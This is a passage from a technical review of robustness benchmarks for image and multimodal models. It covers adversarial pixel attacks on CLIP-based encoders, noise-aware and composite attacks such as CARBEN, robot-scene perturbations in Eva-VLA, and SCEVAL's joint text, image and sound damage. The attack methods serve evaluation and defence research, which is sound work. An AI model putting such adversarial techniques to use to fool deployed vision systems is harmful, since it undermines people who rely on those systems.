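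The multimodal results agree best with the exceptions, fog and contrast, which again do exceptional harm to attack-trained encoders, though in a different kind of model and on a different task. Noise results are mixed. Robust-LLaVA-G's scores fall less than CLIP's under all three kinds of noise on VQAv2, two of the three on COCO captions, and only one on OKVQA. FARE's scores fall more than CLIP's under every kind of noise on all three datasets, even though FARE resists attacks far better. Attack training helped Ford's CIFAR-10 classifier with blur, but Robust-LLaVA-G's captions degrade more than CLIP's under defocus, motion and zoom blur.

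FARE's results are consistent with the geometry. An attack limited to 4/255 can only make small changes to the image, while severe noise moves it much further from the original. If the boundary is not flat, training can remove errors near the original image while leaving more of them further away. The formula works well for classifiers with roughly flat boundaries, but encoders fine-tuned like FARE may not have such boundaries.

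This also limits the 2019 paper's suggestion to use noise tests as a quick check on claims of attack robustness. Ford and colleagues made it after finding that several published defences, which had only hidden their gradients from the attacker, brought no improvement under noise. FARE would probably fail that check, yet it still outperforms CLIP under the strongest attack in both Malik papers. Poor noise results are a reason to test a model with stronger attacks, but they don't prove that its defence is ineffective.

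### Noise added to an attacked picture

In all the results so far, each picture was either attacked or corrupted. The 2026 study by Malik and colleagues also combined the two, by testing a defence that adds random noise to each incoming picture just before the model processes it. With CLIP's ordinary encoder, this raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the attack-trained models, and clean scores barely changed.

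The two stresses therefore partly cancel. Under the stronger attack alone, at eight steps, the CLIP model scores 0% on all four question-answering sets. The worst-single baseline predicts 0% for attack plus noise, and the other two baselines predict no higher. The noise therefore restored every correct answer the model gives under the combined condition.

The explanation is that an attacker tunes thousands of tiny changes to work together, and random noise disrupts their pattern. The researchers measured how similar the encoder's output for each attacked picture was to its output for the clean one, on a scale where 1 means that both point in the same direction. For CLIP, adding noise raised the similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. The attack-trained model's similarity was already about 0.95, so noise had little to restore and hardly changed it.

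How much of the cancellation survives depends on what the attacker knew. In a fixed attack, the attacker computes the change first and the noise arrives afterwards. The model sees $x+\delta+n$, where $n$ is the noise, but the attacker chose $\delta$ to do harm without it. A noise-aware attacker looks for a change that does harm on average over many draws of the noise:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{n}\big[L(x+\delta+n)\big]$$

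Such an attacker keeps only the changes that still work when the picture is disturbed. The result is still not the worst case if the search averages over too few draws of noise. An attacker who could predict the draw would be attacking a fixed picture, so the randomness would offer no protection.

The 2026 paper is inconsistent about which attacker it tested. The main text describes an attack that averages over noise and still reports a substantial benefit. The introduction and the caption of the detailed noise plots in the appendix instead describe an attacker who did not know about the noise. Malik and colleagues add that the benefit does not extend to attackers who know the model fully and adapt to the defence. The result is therefore a measured cancellation for attackers with limited knowledge, and is not evidence that noisy cameras make a model safe.

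Changing the text can have a similar effect. *Robust-LLaVA* placed an irrelevant sentence about clouds over an ancient city before the request for a caption. Under a four-step attack, this raised Robust-LLaVA-G's score from 76.8 to 87.7. Telling the model that the picture had been attacked raised it only to 81.9. The most likely reason is that the attacker had tuned the picture to the original wording, and Malik and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew the new wording could adapt.

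Fixed attacks are especially misleading when they were made to fool another model. FARE's caption score was 117.4 on pictures attacked at four steps to fool the CLIP-based model, the same as on clean pictures, but 35.4 on pictures attacked to fool FARE itself. A benchmark that distributes one set of attacked pictures, as corruption benchmarks do with corrupted ones, would mostly measure how closely each new model resembles the model the pictures were made to fool. The same problem arises for attacks that search over several kinds of change.

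### When noise comes before the attack

Order matters as much for noise and attacks as it did for noise and blur. When someone hangs a printed attack on a wall, the camera adds its noise afterwards and may weaken the attack. But an attacker who edits an already grainy photograph can tune the attack to the existing noise, so that noise does not disrupt it.

In that case, noise may even help the attacker. Ford and colleagues use a theorem about Gaussian noise that holds for any classifier, whether or not its decision boundary is flat. If noise of strength $\sigma$ produces an error rate $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For noise of strength 0.1, this distance is 0.23 at an error rate of 1% and 0.13 at 10%. The more errors a model makes on noisy images, the smaller the change an attacker needs to add to a typical noisy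 image.

A report of a "noise plus attack" test therefore has to state whether the noise or the attack was applied first, whether the attacker's search included the noise, and over how many noise draws. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a high score means that the model is robust or that the noise disrupted the attack.

Ordinary changes don't always cancel in this way either. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy images and tested it on ImageNet-C's most severe Gaussian noise. The classifier was 57% accurate when they added the noise directly but 10% accurate on the published files, which had been lightly compressed in a way people can hardly see. Averaged over the five severities, training on noise raised accuracy by 27 points without the compression and by less than 4 points with it.

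## CARBEN and attacks made of several kinds of change

An attacker can combine several changes to a picture, such as tilting it, shifting its colours and adding noise. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that applies up to six kinds of change to the same picture, one after another, and searches for the order and strengths that do the most harm. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) turns this attack into a benchmark with a public leaderboard.

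Both papers test image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, so their scores don't carry over to multimodal models. They are still the clearest attempt to combine several kinds of change in a single worst-case test.

### Six changes in a searched order

Each change has its own limit:

| Change | Limit |
|---|---|
| Hue | any shift around the colour wheel |
| Saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 times the original |
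| Brightness | up to 0.2 added or subtracted, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 |
| Contrast | pixel values multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | up to 10 degrees either way |
| Small pixel change | up to 4/255 per colour value on ImageNet, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 |

Hsiung and colleagues call the first five changes "semantic". These changes can alter every pixel a lot and still leave the picture looking natural. The attack in the last row is the kind that FARE and similar encoders are trained to resist.

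For a semantic change, the attack needs to find only one number per picture, such as an angle. It starts from a random value within the limit and takes ten steps in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. It then applies the next change to the altered picture.

Six changes can be applied in 720 different orders. The attack uses the classifier's gradients to estimate how much harm each change would do at each position in the order, then picks the order it estimates will do the most harm, instead of trying them all. It revises the order up to five times and stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake.

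The order of the changes matters. Multiplying pixel values by 0.7 and then subtracting 0.2 turns every value below about 0.29 black, while subtracting first blackens only values below 0.2. Shadow detail between those two levels is therefore lost only when the multiplication comes first.

Order also matters for the small pixel change. Hsiung and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier trained to resist such changes. When they changed the contrast first, they fooled it on 58.2% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with 48.8% when they changed the contrast last. Changing the contrast last probably disrupts the attack, as later noise does.

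With all six changes, the same classifier is 7.1% accurate when they are applied in random order and 2.8% accurate when the attack searches for the order. The attack searches for the strengths of the changes in both cases, so neither figure measures accuracy under random changes.

### The leaderboard and its reversal

CARBEN reports four accuracies. "Clean" is accuracy on unaltered images. "AutoAttack" runs four attacks that make only the small pixel change, and an image counts as correct only if all four fail. "Semantic Attacks" applies the other five changes, and "Full Attacks" applies all six. In every case the attacker knows the model completely. CARBEN ranks models by the last column. These are its top three for ImageNet:

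| Model trained against | Clean | AutoAttack | Semantic | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite attacks | 59.96% | 20.94% | 36.21% | 11.65% |
| Pixel changes | 62.42% | 28.94% | 8.95% | 3.13% |
| Pixel changes (wider network) | 68.41% | 38.14% | 9.82% | 1.26% |

The first two models share the same architecture, but the pixel-trained one scores 8 points higher under AutoAttack, 27 points lower under the semantic changes and 8.5 points lower under all six. Ranking all three models by AutoAttack gives the reverse of their order under Full Attacks. The same reversal occurs among the top three on CIFAR-10, which score 41.92%, 56.85% and 66.10% under AutoAttack and 21.70%, 6.56% and 4.88% under Full Attacks.

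Someone who chose a model by AutoAttack alone would pick the wider network, which gets about one image in eighty right under the full attack. A ranking under one attack is therefore poor evidence of how models will rank under others.

The composite-trained model may not be the most robust in general. The benchmark's developers also built the model, and they trained it on the same six changes, within the same limits, that the benchmark uses. ImageNet-C's rules discourage this kind of training. Each model on the leaderboard does best, relative to the others, on the attacks closest to its training, so a fairer comparison would add a change that none of them trained on. Even the top-ranked model is wrong on 88% of images under the full attack.

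The comparison with an ordinary classifier is more informative because that model wasn't trained on any attacks. In the longer paper, its accuracy under the five semantic changes is 20.6%, against 9.0% for the pixel-trained model. Part of the ordinary classifier's lead comes from its higher clean accuracy, but the attack also overturns a smaller share of its correct predictions (73% against 86%). Training against one attack seems to have made the classifier more vulnerable to others, much as attack-trained encoders do unusually badly in fog and at low contrast.

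Hsiung and colleagues also compared rankings for the top ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, an established leaderboard for pixel attacks. The rank correlation with AutoAttack was 0.16 for semantic attacks and 0.38 for full attacks. (The longer paper reports 0.16 for a different comparison, between random and searched orders.) With only ten models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The models were chosen because they ranked highest under AutoAttack, so their AutoAttack scores are probably similar, which would lower the correlation. The reversals on the leaderboard are stronger evidence than these correlations.

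### The three baselines under attack

The longer paper also reports accuracy under each semantic change alone, so the three baselines can be tested on five changes combined. Of the single changes, hue lowers accuracy the most for all three models below, so the worst-single figure comes from hue.

| ImageNet model | Clean | Worst-single | Multiplicative | Additive | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
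| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 37.3% | 28.2% | 20.6% |
| Pixel-trained | 62.4% | 38.1% | 22.4% | 7.4% | 9.0% |
| Composite-trained | 60.0% | 51.0% | 43.3% | 41.4% | 38.9% |

The worst-single baseline is far too optimistic for each model. This is expected, since an attacker allowed to use five changes can do at least as much harm as one allowed to use only hue.

The ordinary classifier scores 7.6 points below even the additive baseline. It must therefore classify at least 7.6% of all images correctly under each of the five attacks separately but misclassify them under the combination. Some of these failures may come from a more intensive search, because the composite attack goes through its components several times. The composite-trained model is also below the additive baseline, but only by 2.5 points, and its scores vary by about that much between runs. The pixel-trained model scores just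 above the baseline, so it is unclear whether the combination caused new failures for that model.

### Separate limits and their sum

Each change in the composite attack can go up to its own full limit, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attack divides one budget among its changes. A low CARBEN score may therefore occur because the changes reinforce one another, or simply because the picture changed more in total.

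Combining enough mild changes can also make a picture unreadable or alter what it shows. A mid-grey pixel with a value of 0.5 drops to 0.15 after the strongest permitted contrast and brightness changes, even before any change to hue, saturation or angle. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023), which studies image transformations as a way to build attacks, warns that applying them in series may distort images drastically.

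The limit on hue allows a shift of any size. Even a modest shift turns an orange yellow, and ImageNet has separate classes for oranges and lemons. A classifier can usually still distinguish them by shape and texture, but a multimodal model may be asked "What colour is the car?", and a hue attack changes the correct answer to that question, as inverting the colours does in *VLM-RobustBench*.

A composite test for multimodal models therefore needs a limit on the combined change as well as on each separate change. People can check the items, as in occlusion tests, but they need to see the pictures with all changes applied.

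### Longer attacks and weak searches

A worst-case score depends on how well the attack searches for failures. Hsiung and colleagues tried adjusting all the strengths at once instead of one after another. This found fewer failures, perhaps because the search has more numbers to handle at each step. On CIFAR-10, adjusting the strengths together in the full attack made the pixel-trained model misclassify 72.0% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 95.8% when adjusting them one after another. The model's accuracy under the same limits was about 24% with the first search and 3.7% with the second.

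*Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) goes further by letting an attack repeat a change. If it rotates a picture twice, each rotation may be at most 5 degrees, which keeps the total within 10. The program generates many sequences of up to eight changes, keeps those that fool the classifier while altering the picture least, and varies them to produce new ones.

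On one attack-trained ImageNet classifier, the results were as follows:

| Sequence | Search | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Each change once | random | 50.8% |
| Each change once | systematic | 46.5% |
| Repeats allowed | random | 38.6% |
| Repeats allowed | systematic | 30.8% |

The classifier is the same in every row, so reporting only the first figure would have overstated its robustness by at least 20 points.

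Some of the gain may come from looser limits. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that two hue shifts don't strictly stay within the range set for one, because the second starts from an already altered picture. In the one case where they isolated the effect of repetition, rotating three times instead of once lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 61.6% to 60.3%. Their comparison also gave the original attack two steps per change, where Hsiung and colleagues had used ten, so it doesn't show how much the longer sequences add to the attack at full strength.

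A report on a composite attack should therefore state the number of steps, restarts and orders tried, and whether the attack could repeat a change. It also helps to show that accuracy has stopped falling as the search continues, though a better attack may still exist.

### A worst case is not a failure rate

The pixel-trained model's semantic score of 8.95% means that the attack found a harmful combination for about 91% of images, counting those the model already got wrong. It doesn't mean that the model misclassifies 91% of photographs with unusual colour and lighting, because the attack picks the worst shift for each image separately. A filter on a lens, one of the everyday causes that Hsiung and colleagues use to motivate their test, shifts the colours of every photograph in the same way.

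An experiment on robots shows how large the gap can be. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, changed simulated LIBERO scenes in three ways: they turned objects, moved a light, and placed pictures such as barcodes on the table. They compared random settings with settings that a search had selected for causing failures. These are the failure rates for π0.5, which fails 4% of the time in unaltered scenes:

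| Change | Random settings | Searched settings |
|---|---|---|
| Object orientation | 35% | 86% |
| Lighting | 5% | 12% |
| Picture on the table | 12% | 46% |

The worst settings can occupy a small part of the permitted range. In one group of tasks, π0.5 failed 98% of the time at the worst object orientations. When Liu and colleagues sampled from a spread ten times as wide around those orientations, it failed 18% of the time, the same as with random settings. Even the failure rates for random settings don't measure how often the model would fail in use, because real cups and bowls don't take every orientation equally often. Some orientations, such as a bowl turned upside down, could also make a task impossible for any robot.

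Worst-case scores are still the right measure when someone is trying to cause a failure. *Position* (2024), a paper on defending against attacks, argues that combined attacks may be more realistic for security-critical uses because an attacker will keep exploiting any weakness and can combine several changes in one image.

### What exists for multimodal models

As of December 2026, no benchmark appears to give multimodal models a score like CARBEN's. *Eva-VLA* searches over each of its three changes separately. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) attacks vision-language models through lighting alone, and *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) through wrinkle-like distortions alone. Malik and colleagues limit their image attacks to small pixel changes. Some attacks alter both the image and the text. For example, *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026)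 changes the text first and then the image, to produce attacks that also work on other models. Combinations are not yet routine for classifiers either. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 18 kinds of semantic change but leaves combining them to future work.

The closest counterpart is *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, October 2026), which generates many small edits to a picture and many rewordings of its text, then tests each edit alone, each rewording alone, and up to 1,000 pairs of an edit and a rewording. In one case, the picture shows two women playing tennis. The edit alters the shade and texture of the court, and the rewording changes the caption from "Two women play tennis on a blue court" to "Two females are playing tennis on a blue court". The model accepts the caption after either change alone but rejects it after both.

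A second AI model judges whether each altered item still has its original answer. Human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of the failures this procedure reported.

Across the six combinations of task and model in the main experiment, between 9% and 20% of the tested pairs of changes caused a failure that neither change caused alone. Yet 98.2% of the test items had at least one such pair. Neither figure estimates how often a model would fail in use, because the program first tries pairs in which the model handles each change correctly on its own.

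VLTest also shows why content must be checked with both changes applied. Among the pairs of edits and rewordings that made a model depart from the original answer, 8.3% had changed the correct answer, though neither change did so alone. A benchmark that checked the edits and rewordings separately would have counted these as model failures.

Where a model's output scores were available, Duan and colleagues checked whether the separate tests predicted its failures under pairs of changes. They used the margin, which is how strongly a model favours the correct answer over the wrong one it eventually gives. Suppose the margin is 2.0 for the original item, 0.8 after the image edit and 0.9 after the rewording. The separate changes lower it by 1.2 and 1.1, so together they should lower it by 2.3, to −0.3. The model should then answer wrongly, although it passed both single tests.

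This sum correctly predicts 83.5% of the classifiable failures. In the other 16.5%, it predicts that the model will still prefer the correct answer. Single-condition tests may therefore provide much more information about combinations if researchers record margins as well as accuracy. It is less clear how well the sum would forecast failures, because the analysis covers only pairs that did fail. Even in those pairs, the margin usually fell by less than the sum predicted, so the sum might also predict many failures that never happen.

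## SCEVAL and joint damage to text, image and sound

Researchers were combining ordinary damage to images and text three years before VLTest. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 ways of adapting a pretrained model to a new task. Most of the benchmark damages either the image or the text, but a small extra test pairs four image corruptions (Gaussian noise, zoom blur, JPEG compression and snow) with three text changes (scanning errors, swapped synonyms, and translation into another language and back).

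In the SCEVAL tests, two kinds of damage together could cause a larger loss than one alone. Scanning errors and zoom blur were each the most harmful change of their kind when applied alone, and were also the most harmful in pairs.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the additive and multiplicative baselines both predict a larger loss from two changes than from one. On VQAv2, one of the methods keeps an average of 85.8% of its clean accuracy across all image corruptions and 77.6% across all text corruptions. Multiplying these figures predicts 67% under both, and adding the losses predicts 63%. Chen and colleagues did not compare their joint results with any such prediction, so their test does not show whether the two kinds of damage interact.

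### What SCEVAL damages

*Modality Fault Lines*, from August 2026, introduced SCEVAL, which makes that comparison and adds sound. Its questions are about short videos or pictures with a soundtrack, and come from three existing benchmarks, Social-IQ, OmniBench and VALOR. The researchers took 100 questions from each, and annotators removed the faulty ones, which left 273.

SCEVAL has 14 kinds of damage (four for text, seven for images and three for sound), each at severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70. As in other benchmarks, these severities have no common unit. Severity 30 can mean that 30% of the words are missing, a patch covers 30% of the picture, 30% of the soundtrack is silent, or the picture has noise with a standard deviation of 40.

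"Text" here means the question. The answer options, the only other text in the prompt, stay intact. Damaging the text therefore makes the question harder to understand but leaves the evidence about the scene unchanged. For example, "Who laughs before the woman sits down?" might become "Who laughs the woman sits?", which no longer specifies whether the laugh came before or after. Wan and Wang also damage the question, and in *M3-Test* they left out datasets whose pictures contain writing, so that the effects of a damaged question could not be confused with trouble reading the picture.

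Fourteen models took the single-condition tests, six of them from Google's Gemini family. At severity 70, image noise, missing words and shuffled words did the most harm, each lowering accuracy by about 11 points on average. Silencing or cutting out part of the sound lowered it by about 7 points. Defocus blur and low resolution lowered it by only about 1 point each, although blur was among the worst corruptions in BENCH-C. Many of SCEVAL's questions are about how people behave, which a model can often judge without fine detail.

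Four models were tested on the full set of 29 joint conditions: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and MiniCPM-o 4.5. Six of these conditions damage text and image, six damage text and sound, six damage image and sound, and 11 damage all three. All 14 models were tested on a shorter set of 12.

### Two drops, and which single condition counts

SCEVAL reports two differences for a joint condition $c$:

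$$\Delta_{\text{base}}(c) = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}(c), \qquad \Delta_{\text{single}}(c) = \text{Acc}_{\text{worst single}} - \text{Acc}(c)$$

The first is the drop from the clean score. The second is positive when the joint condition is worse than the worst corresponding single condition.

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 73.63% on clean inputs and 63.01% when 30% of the words are missing and the picture has heavy noise (severity 70), a drop of 10.6 points. The combined score is only 1.1 points below the model's lowest score under a single type of damage, 64.10%.

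But that 64.10% comes from questions with 70% of their words missing, while the joint condition removes only 30%. The model scores 72.21% with 30% of the words missing and 70.37% under heavy noise. Its score under the joint condition is 7.4 points below the lower of these two.

The choice of comparison changes the main count. With the worst single condition at any severity, three of Qwen's 29 joint conditions fall below it, two of them by less than a quarter of a point. None do for the two Gemini models or for MiniCPM. With the single conditions that actually make up each combination, the count for Qwen rises from three to nine. For Gemini 3 Flash it rises from none to one, by 0.4 points. (The published tables don't give the lower-severity scores needed to repeat this for the other two models.)

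Both comparisons are legitimate. A buyer needs the researchers' version to learn whether joint damage can be worse than any damage to a single channel, but testing whether noise does extra harm once words are missing requires matching severities.

### Three random draws and a worst one

Dropping 30% of a question's words can produce many different versions, some harder than others. For changes like this, SCEVAL therefore draws up to three random versions of each item and averages the results. A question that a model answers correctly in two of three versions counts as two-thirds correct.

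The worst-variant score is the lowest of the three accuracies. With 70% of the words missing, Qwen averages 64.10%, and its worst draw gives 62.55%. In the 12 cases the researchers list, the gap is 1.4 to 2.6 points, so the averages don't depend much on one unusually high draw.

A small gap doesn't mean that the model is stable on individual questions. If it got every question wrong in exactly one of the three versions, with the failures spread evenly, the average and the worst-variant score would both be 67%. Only a count of questions answered correctly in all three versions, like the one Wan and Wang used, would reveal this instability, because the count would be zero.

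The researchers estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 273 questions at random from the full set of 273, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two conditions, they also used McNemar's test, which ignores questions with the same result in both conditions and checks whether the rest changed mostly in one direction. They also corrected for the number of comparisons.

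These methods suit the design because every condition starts from the same questions. The published intervals are harder to trust, because those for the four headline comparisons all extend exactly 1.00 point either side of the estimate. Resampling would normally produce different widths for comparisons that involve different models and effect sizes.

The evidence that Qwen scores lower under its worst joint condition than under its worst single one is also thin. The difference in the test table is 0.73 points, not 1.09, and its interval, from −0.27 to 1.73, includes zero. However, the difference is significant by McNemar's test, with a corrected p-value of 0.034.

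### Less text, better answers

The table gives scores for text and image damage. The last column is a triple condition that also silences 30% of the sound. "Heavy" noise is severity 70.

| Model | Clean | 70% of words missing | Heavy noise | 30% missing, heavy noise | 70% missing, heavy noise | 70% missing, heavy noise, part of sound silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.15% | 72.57% | 73.57% | 76.60% | 77.75% | 73.92% |
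| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.95% | 67.40% | 67.79% | 70.14% | 71.43% | 75.48% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.63% | 64.10% | 70.37% | 63.01% | 65.88% | 63.86% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.50% | 63.14% | 65.41% | 63.45% | 65.05% | 63.42% |

The researchers conclude that the worst joint condition for all four models combines light text damage with heavy noise. Their figures support this for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen. The triple condition scores 0.03 points lower for MiniCPM, which is a tie, and 2.7 points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

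A more consistent finding is that, under heavy noise, accuracy recovers when more of the text is removed. Removing 70% of the words instead of 30% raises the scores of all four models by 1.2 to 2.9 points. In the shorter test, it raises the scores of all 14 models by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Without image damage, removing the extra words lowers Qwen's accuracy from 72.2% to 64.1%, as expected.

The 14-out-of-14 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models answered the same damaged questions and many of them are closely related. One unlucky set of deletions at the lighter level could lower all their scores.

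The researchers suggest that a visibly broken question makes a model rely differently on the picture. A related idea appears in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026), which crosses six levels of image blur with six levels of text noise. The noise replaces some words in a passage with random ones, and its researchers treat misplaced words and broken syntax as signs that the passage is unreliable. A model that recognises these signs could give the text less weight. But the text in that experiment is a second source of evidence, which a model can set aside. SCEVAL's text is the question, so a model that sets it aside has only the answer options to indicate what to look for.

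Light damage could also do harm by removing a word such as "not" or "before", which may leave a question that reads well but asks something else. When most of the words are missing, a model can detect the damage and choose the option that best fits the scene. Testing this would require asking people how they interpret each damaged question.

Neither explanation accounts for the results when part of the sound is also silent. In those tests, accuracy falls with heavier text damage in 15 of 16 comparisons, across four models, two levels of noise and two lengths of silence.

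A better-controlled test would delete the same words at each heavier level as at the lighter ones, plus some more. The blur experiment handles its replacements this way. Once a word is replaced, the same substitute stays in place at every higher level, so any recovery at a higher level can't come from a luckier choice of words.

### "Non-additive" does not mean "always worse"

The researchers describe joint damage as non-additive, meaning that the result is either milder or more severe than the additive baseline. Across the four models and four ways of combining channels, all 16 average results are milder than that baseline, although five of the differences are not statistically significant.

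The averages also hide opposite results. The table shows the additive predictions for text and image damage, calculated from the single-condition scores at matching severities:

| Words missing | Noise severity | Qwen, predicted | Qwen, observed | Gemini 3 Flash, predicted | Gemini 3 Flash, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 70.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 71.6% |
| 30% | 70 | 69.0% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 70.1% |
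| 70% | 30 | 62.8% | 70.4% | 61.0% | 72.5% |
| 70% | 70 | 60.8% | 65.9% | 54.2% | 71.4% |

Qwen's four results range from 6 points harsher than the additive prediction to nearly 8 points milder. These differences largely cancel out, so the average, 0.9 points milder, makes the model look almost perfectly additive when it isn't. The researchers call the two harsher cases "mildly super-additive", but in the second row the observed score is well below the additive, multiplicative and worst-single baselines. If every test used the same items, about 6% of them would have to be new failures caused by the combination.

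Two kinds of damage can also have similar effects alone but different effects when combined with a third. Qwen scores 64.1% with 70% of the words missing and 65.2% with the words heavily shuffled. With heavy noise added, those scores are 65.9% and 72.7%. MiniCPM scores 1.8 points lower with shuffled words than with missing words, but 7.5 points higher when noise is added to both.

Adding heavy image noise to shuffled questions raises the scores of all four models by 3.5 to 11.2 points, with MiniCPM rising from 61.4% to 72.6%. Noise also raises all four scores when 70% of the words are missing. Noise is unlikely to help that much, so the joint tests may have used easier items than the single-condition tests, or differed in some other way. Comparing two joint conditions is therefore safer than comparing a joint condition with a single one, and the finding that joint damage is less than additive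 depends on joint-to-single comparisons. If the joint items were easier, the extra harm in Qwen's worst condition would be larger than it appears.

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) used a different design in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* and found a strong effect in the other direction. They gave ten models a video, a sound and a written description of the same thing, such as a dog barking, and tested all eight combinations of keeping each input or replacing it with material about something else. On the set with AI-generated videos and sounds, the models averaged 90.0% accuracy with everything intact. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points and replacing only the video lowered it by 6.1, so the additive baseline for replacing both is 64.4%. The observed accuracy was 36.4%.

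The likely reason is redundancy, as with the robot's two cameras in *LIBERO-Occ*. When the text and the video are both replaced, only the sound can identify the dog, and these models make little use of it. The result doesn't apply directly to degraded inputs, because the replaced channels point to wrong answers and noise doesn't. But it shows why the role of the text matters. Here the text and the picture carry the same fact, whereas in SCEVAL the picture can't replace missing words of the question.

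### The items that annotators rejected

Damage can leave a question with no answer. SCEVAL deals with this by having annotators look at every damaged picture and listen to every damaged soundtrack, 19,944 in all, and reject those they can no longer interpret. The models' scores cover only the rest. These are the shares rejected for the four worst-affected changes, with noise for comparison:

| Change | Severity 10 | Severity 30 | Severity 50 | Severity 70 |
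|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 7.8% | 32.7% | 64.9% | 82.7% |
| Silenced sound | 6.0% | 18.8% | 35.4% | 55.6% |
| Darkening | 3.2% | 7.2% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Removed sound | 5.9% | 16.8% | 31.5% | 47.5% |
| Noise | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

Rejecting uninterpretable items makes the test easier as the damage gets worse, although it is a reasonable thing to do. Suppose a model gets 90% of a test's 60 easy questions right and 65% of its 40 hard ones, so its clean score is 80%. Heavy occlusion leaves only 15 easy questions and two hard ones interpretable. The model would score 87% on clean versions of those 17. If occlusion lowers that by 7 points, the model scores 80%, the same as its clean score on the full set, and the occlusion appears to have had no effect.

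The remedy is to compare the damaged items with clean versions of the same items. The researchers state that they never compare scores across unmatched sets, but they calculate every drop in their main table from one clean score per model. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop under heavy occlusion is 84.15 − 82.88 = 1.27 points, where 84.15% is its score on the full set.

Occlusion therefore looks much less harmful in SCEVAL than it probably is. Gemini 3 Flash scores between 80.3% and 80.9% at all four severities, while the share of rejected items rises from 8% to 83%. The heaviest occlusion lowers the average score of the 14 models by only 3 points, about a quarter of the loss from noise. The researchers acknowledge the problem and treat their figures for the four worst-affected changes as lower limits on the damage.

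The same bias explains some of the apparent gains in the joint tests. Gemini 3 Flash scores 85.2% when a patch covers 30% of the picture and half the sound is silent, 4.2 points more than on clean inputs. Annotators rejected about a third of the items for each change, so about 43% of the items would remain after both if the two sets of rejections were unrelated. All the joint conditions in which a model scores higher than on clean inputs involve damaged sound.

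Selection also makes joint damage look milder than the sum of the separate effects. A single condition passes through one filter, but combined image and sound damage passes through two, which leaves an even easier set. For three of the four models, the average score is higher with text, image and sound all damaged than with only text and image damaged, by 5.3 points for Gemini 3 Flash. That model also shows the largest interaction in the study under the triple conditions, where the damage is 22.6 points milder than the sum of the separate effects, probably in part because of selection.

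The filter can't explain all the improvements. It removes almost no noisy pictures and doesn't apply to text, so it doesn't account for the improvements when noise is combined with missing or shuffled words. It also doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 0.9 points at low resolution, where annotators rejected only 1.4% of items. That gain amounts to two or three questions and may be due to chance.

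### Whether people could still answer

A damaged picture may still be interpretable but lack the information needed to answer a question. In a separate check, annotators answered a sample of damaged items before seeing the official answer, then judged whether that answer was still defensible.

| Condition | People's accuracy | Official answer still defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.7% | 99.3% |
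| Worst text damage | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Worst image damage | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Worst sound damage | 89.6% | 95.1% |
| Worst text and image damage | 80.4% | 88.5% |
| Worst damage to all three | 76.2% | 84.8% |

In the hardest condition, about one item in seven no longer supports its official answer, so a model that reasons well from the damaged input may be marked wrong. The share of such items also grows as more channels are damaged. Ignoring this would overstate the harm of combining damage, while removing these items without comparing against clean scores on the remaining ones understates it.

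The researchers then kept only items that were still answerable and compared each with its clean version. Under the worst text and image damage, models lost 12.0 points and people lost 3.2. When text, image and sound were all damaged, models lost 15.5 points and people lost 4.6. The models' losses are larger than the average drops in the four-model tests, which fits the idea that unmatched comparisons understate the damage.

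This is good evidence that broken questions don't explain most of the decline. The gap between models and people is less certain, because an item stayed in the test only if people could still answer it. That rule removes many of the items people would have got wrong, which makes people look more robust than they are.

Al Nazi and colleagues kept unanswerable items and added an option to decline. When all three channels were replaced, annotators judged declining to be right for about 98% of items, but no model declined on more than 82%, and one declined on only about 13%. Their design uses the same items in every condition, so accuracy under heavy damage isn't inflated by an easier set. It also tests whether a model declines when a question can't be answered from the input, which SCEVAL can't test because its filter removes those items. However, a single accuracy figure then mixes answering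 and declining, so a report has to show them separately.

### Other limits

The main SCEVAL results come from multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes find the answer by elimination. Given only the answer options, the models got 30.0% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In a smaller test without options, the drops were 1.5 to 2.8 points larger than in the multiple-choice tests. Heavy noise with 30% of the words missing again did more harm than heavy noise with 70% missing, so the multiple-choice format doesn't create this pattern. The format probably does make models look a little more robust.

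Nobody searched for the most harmful deletions or noise. The worst case is only the worst of three random draws, so the results give no upper limit on the damage an attacker could do by choosing which words to remove.

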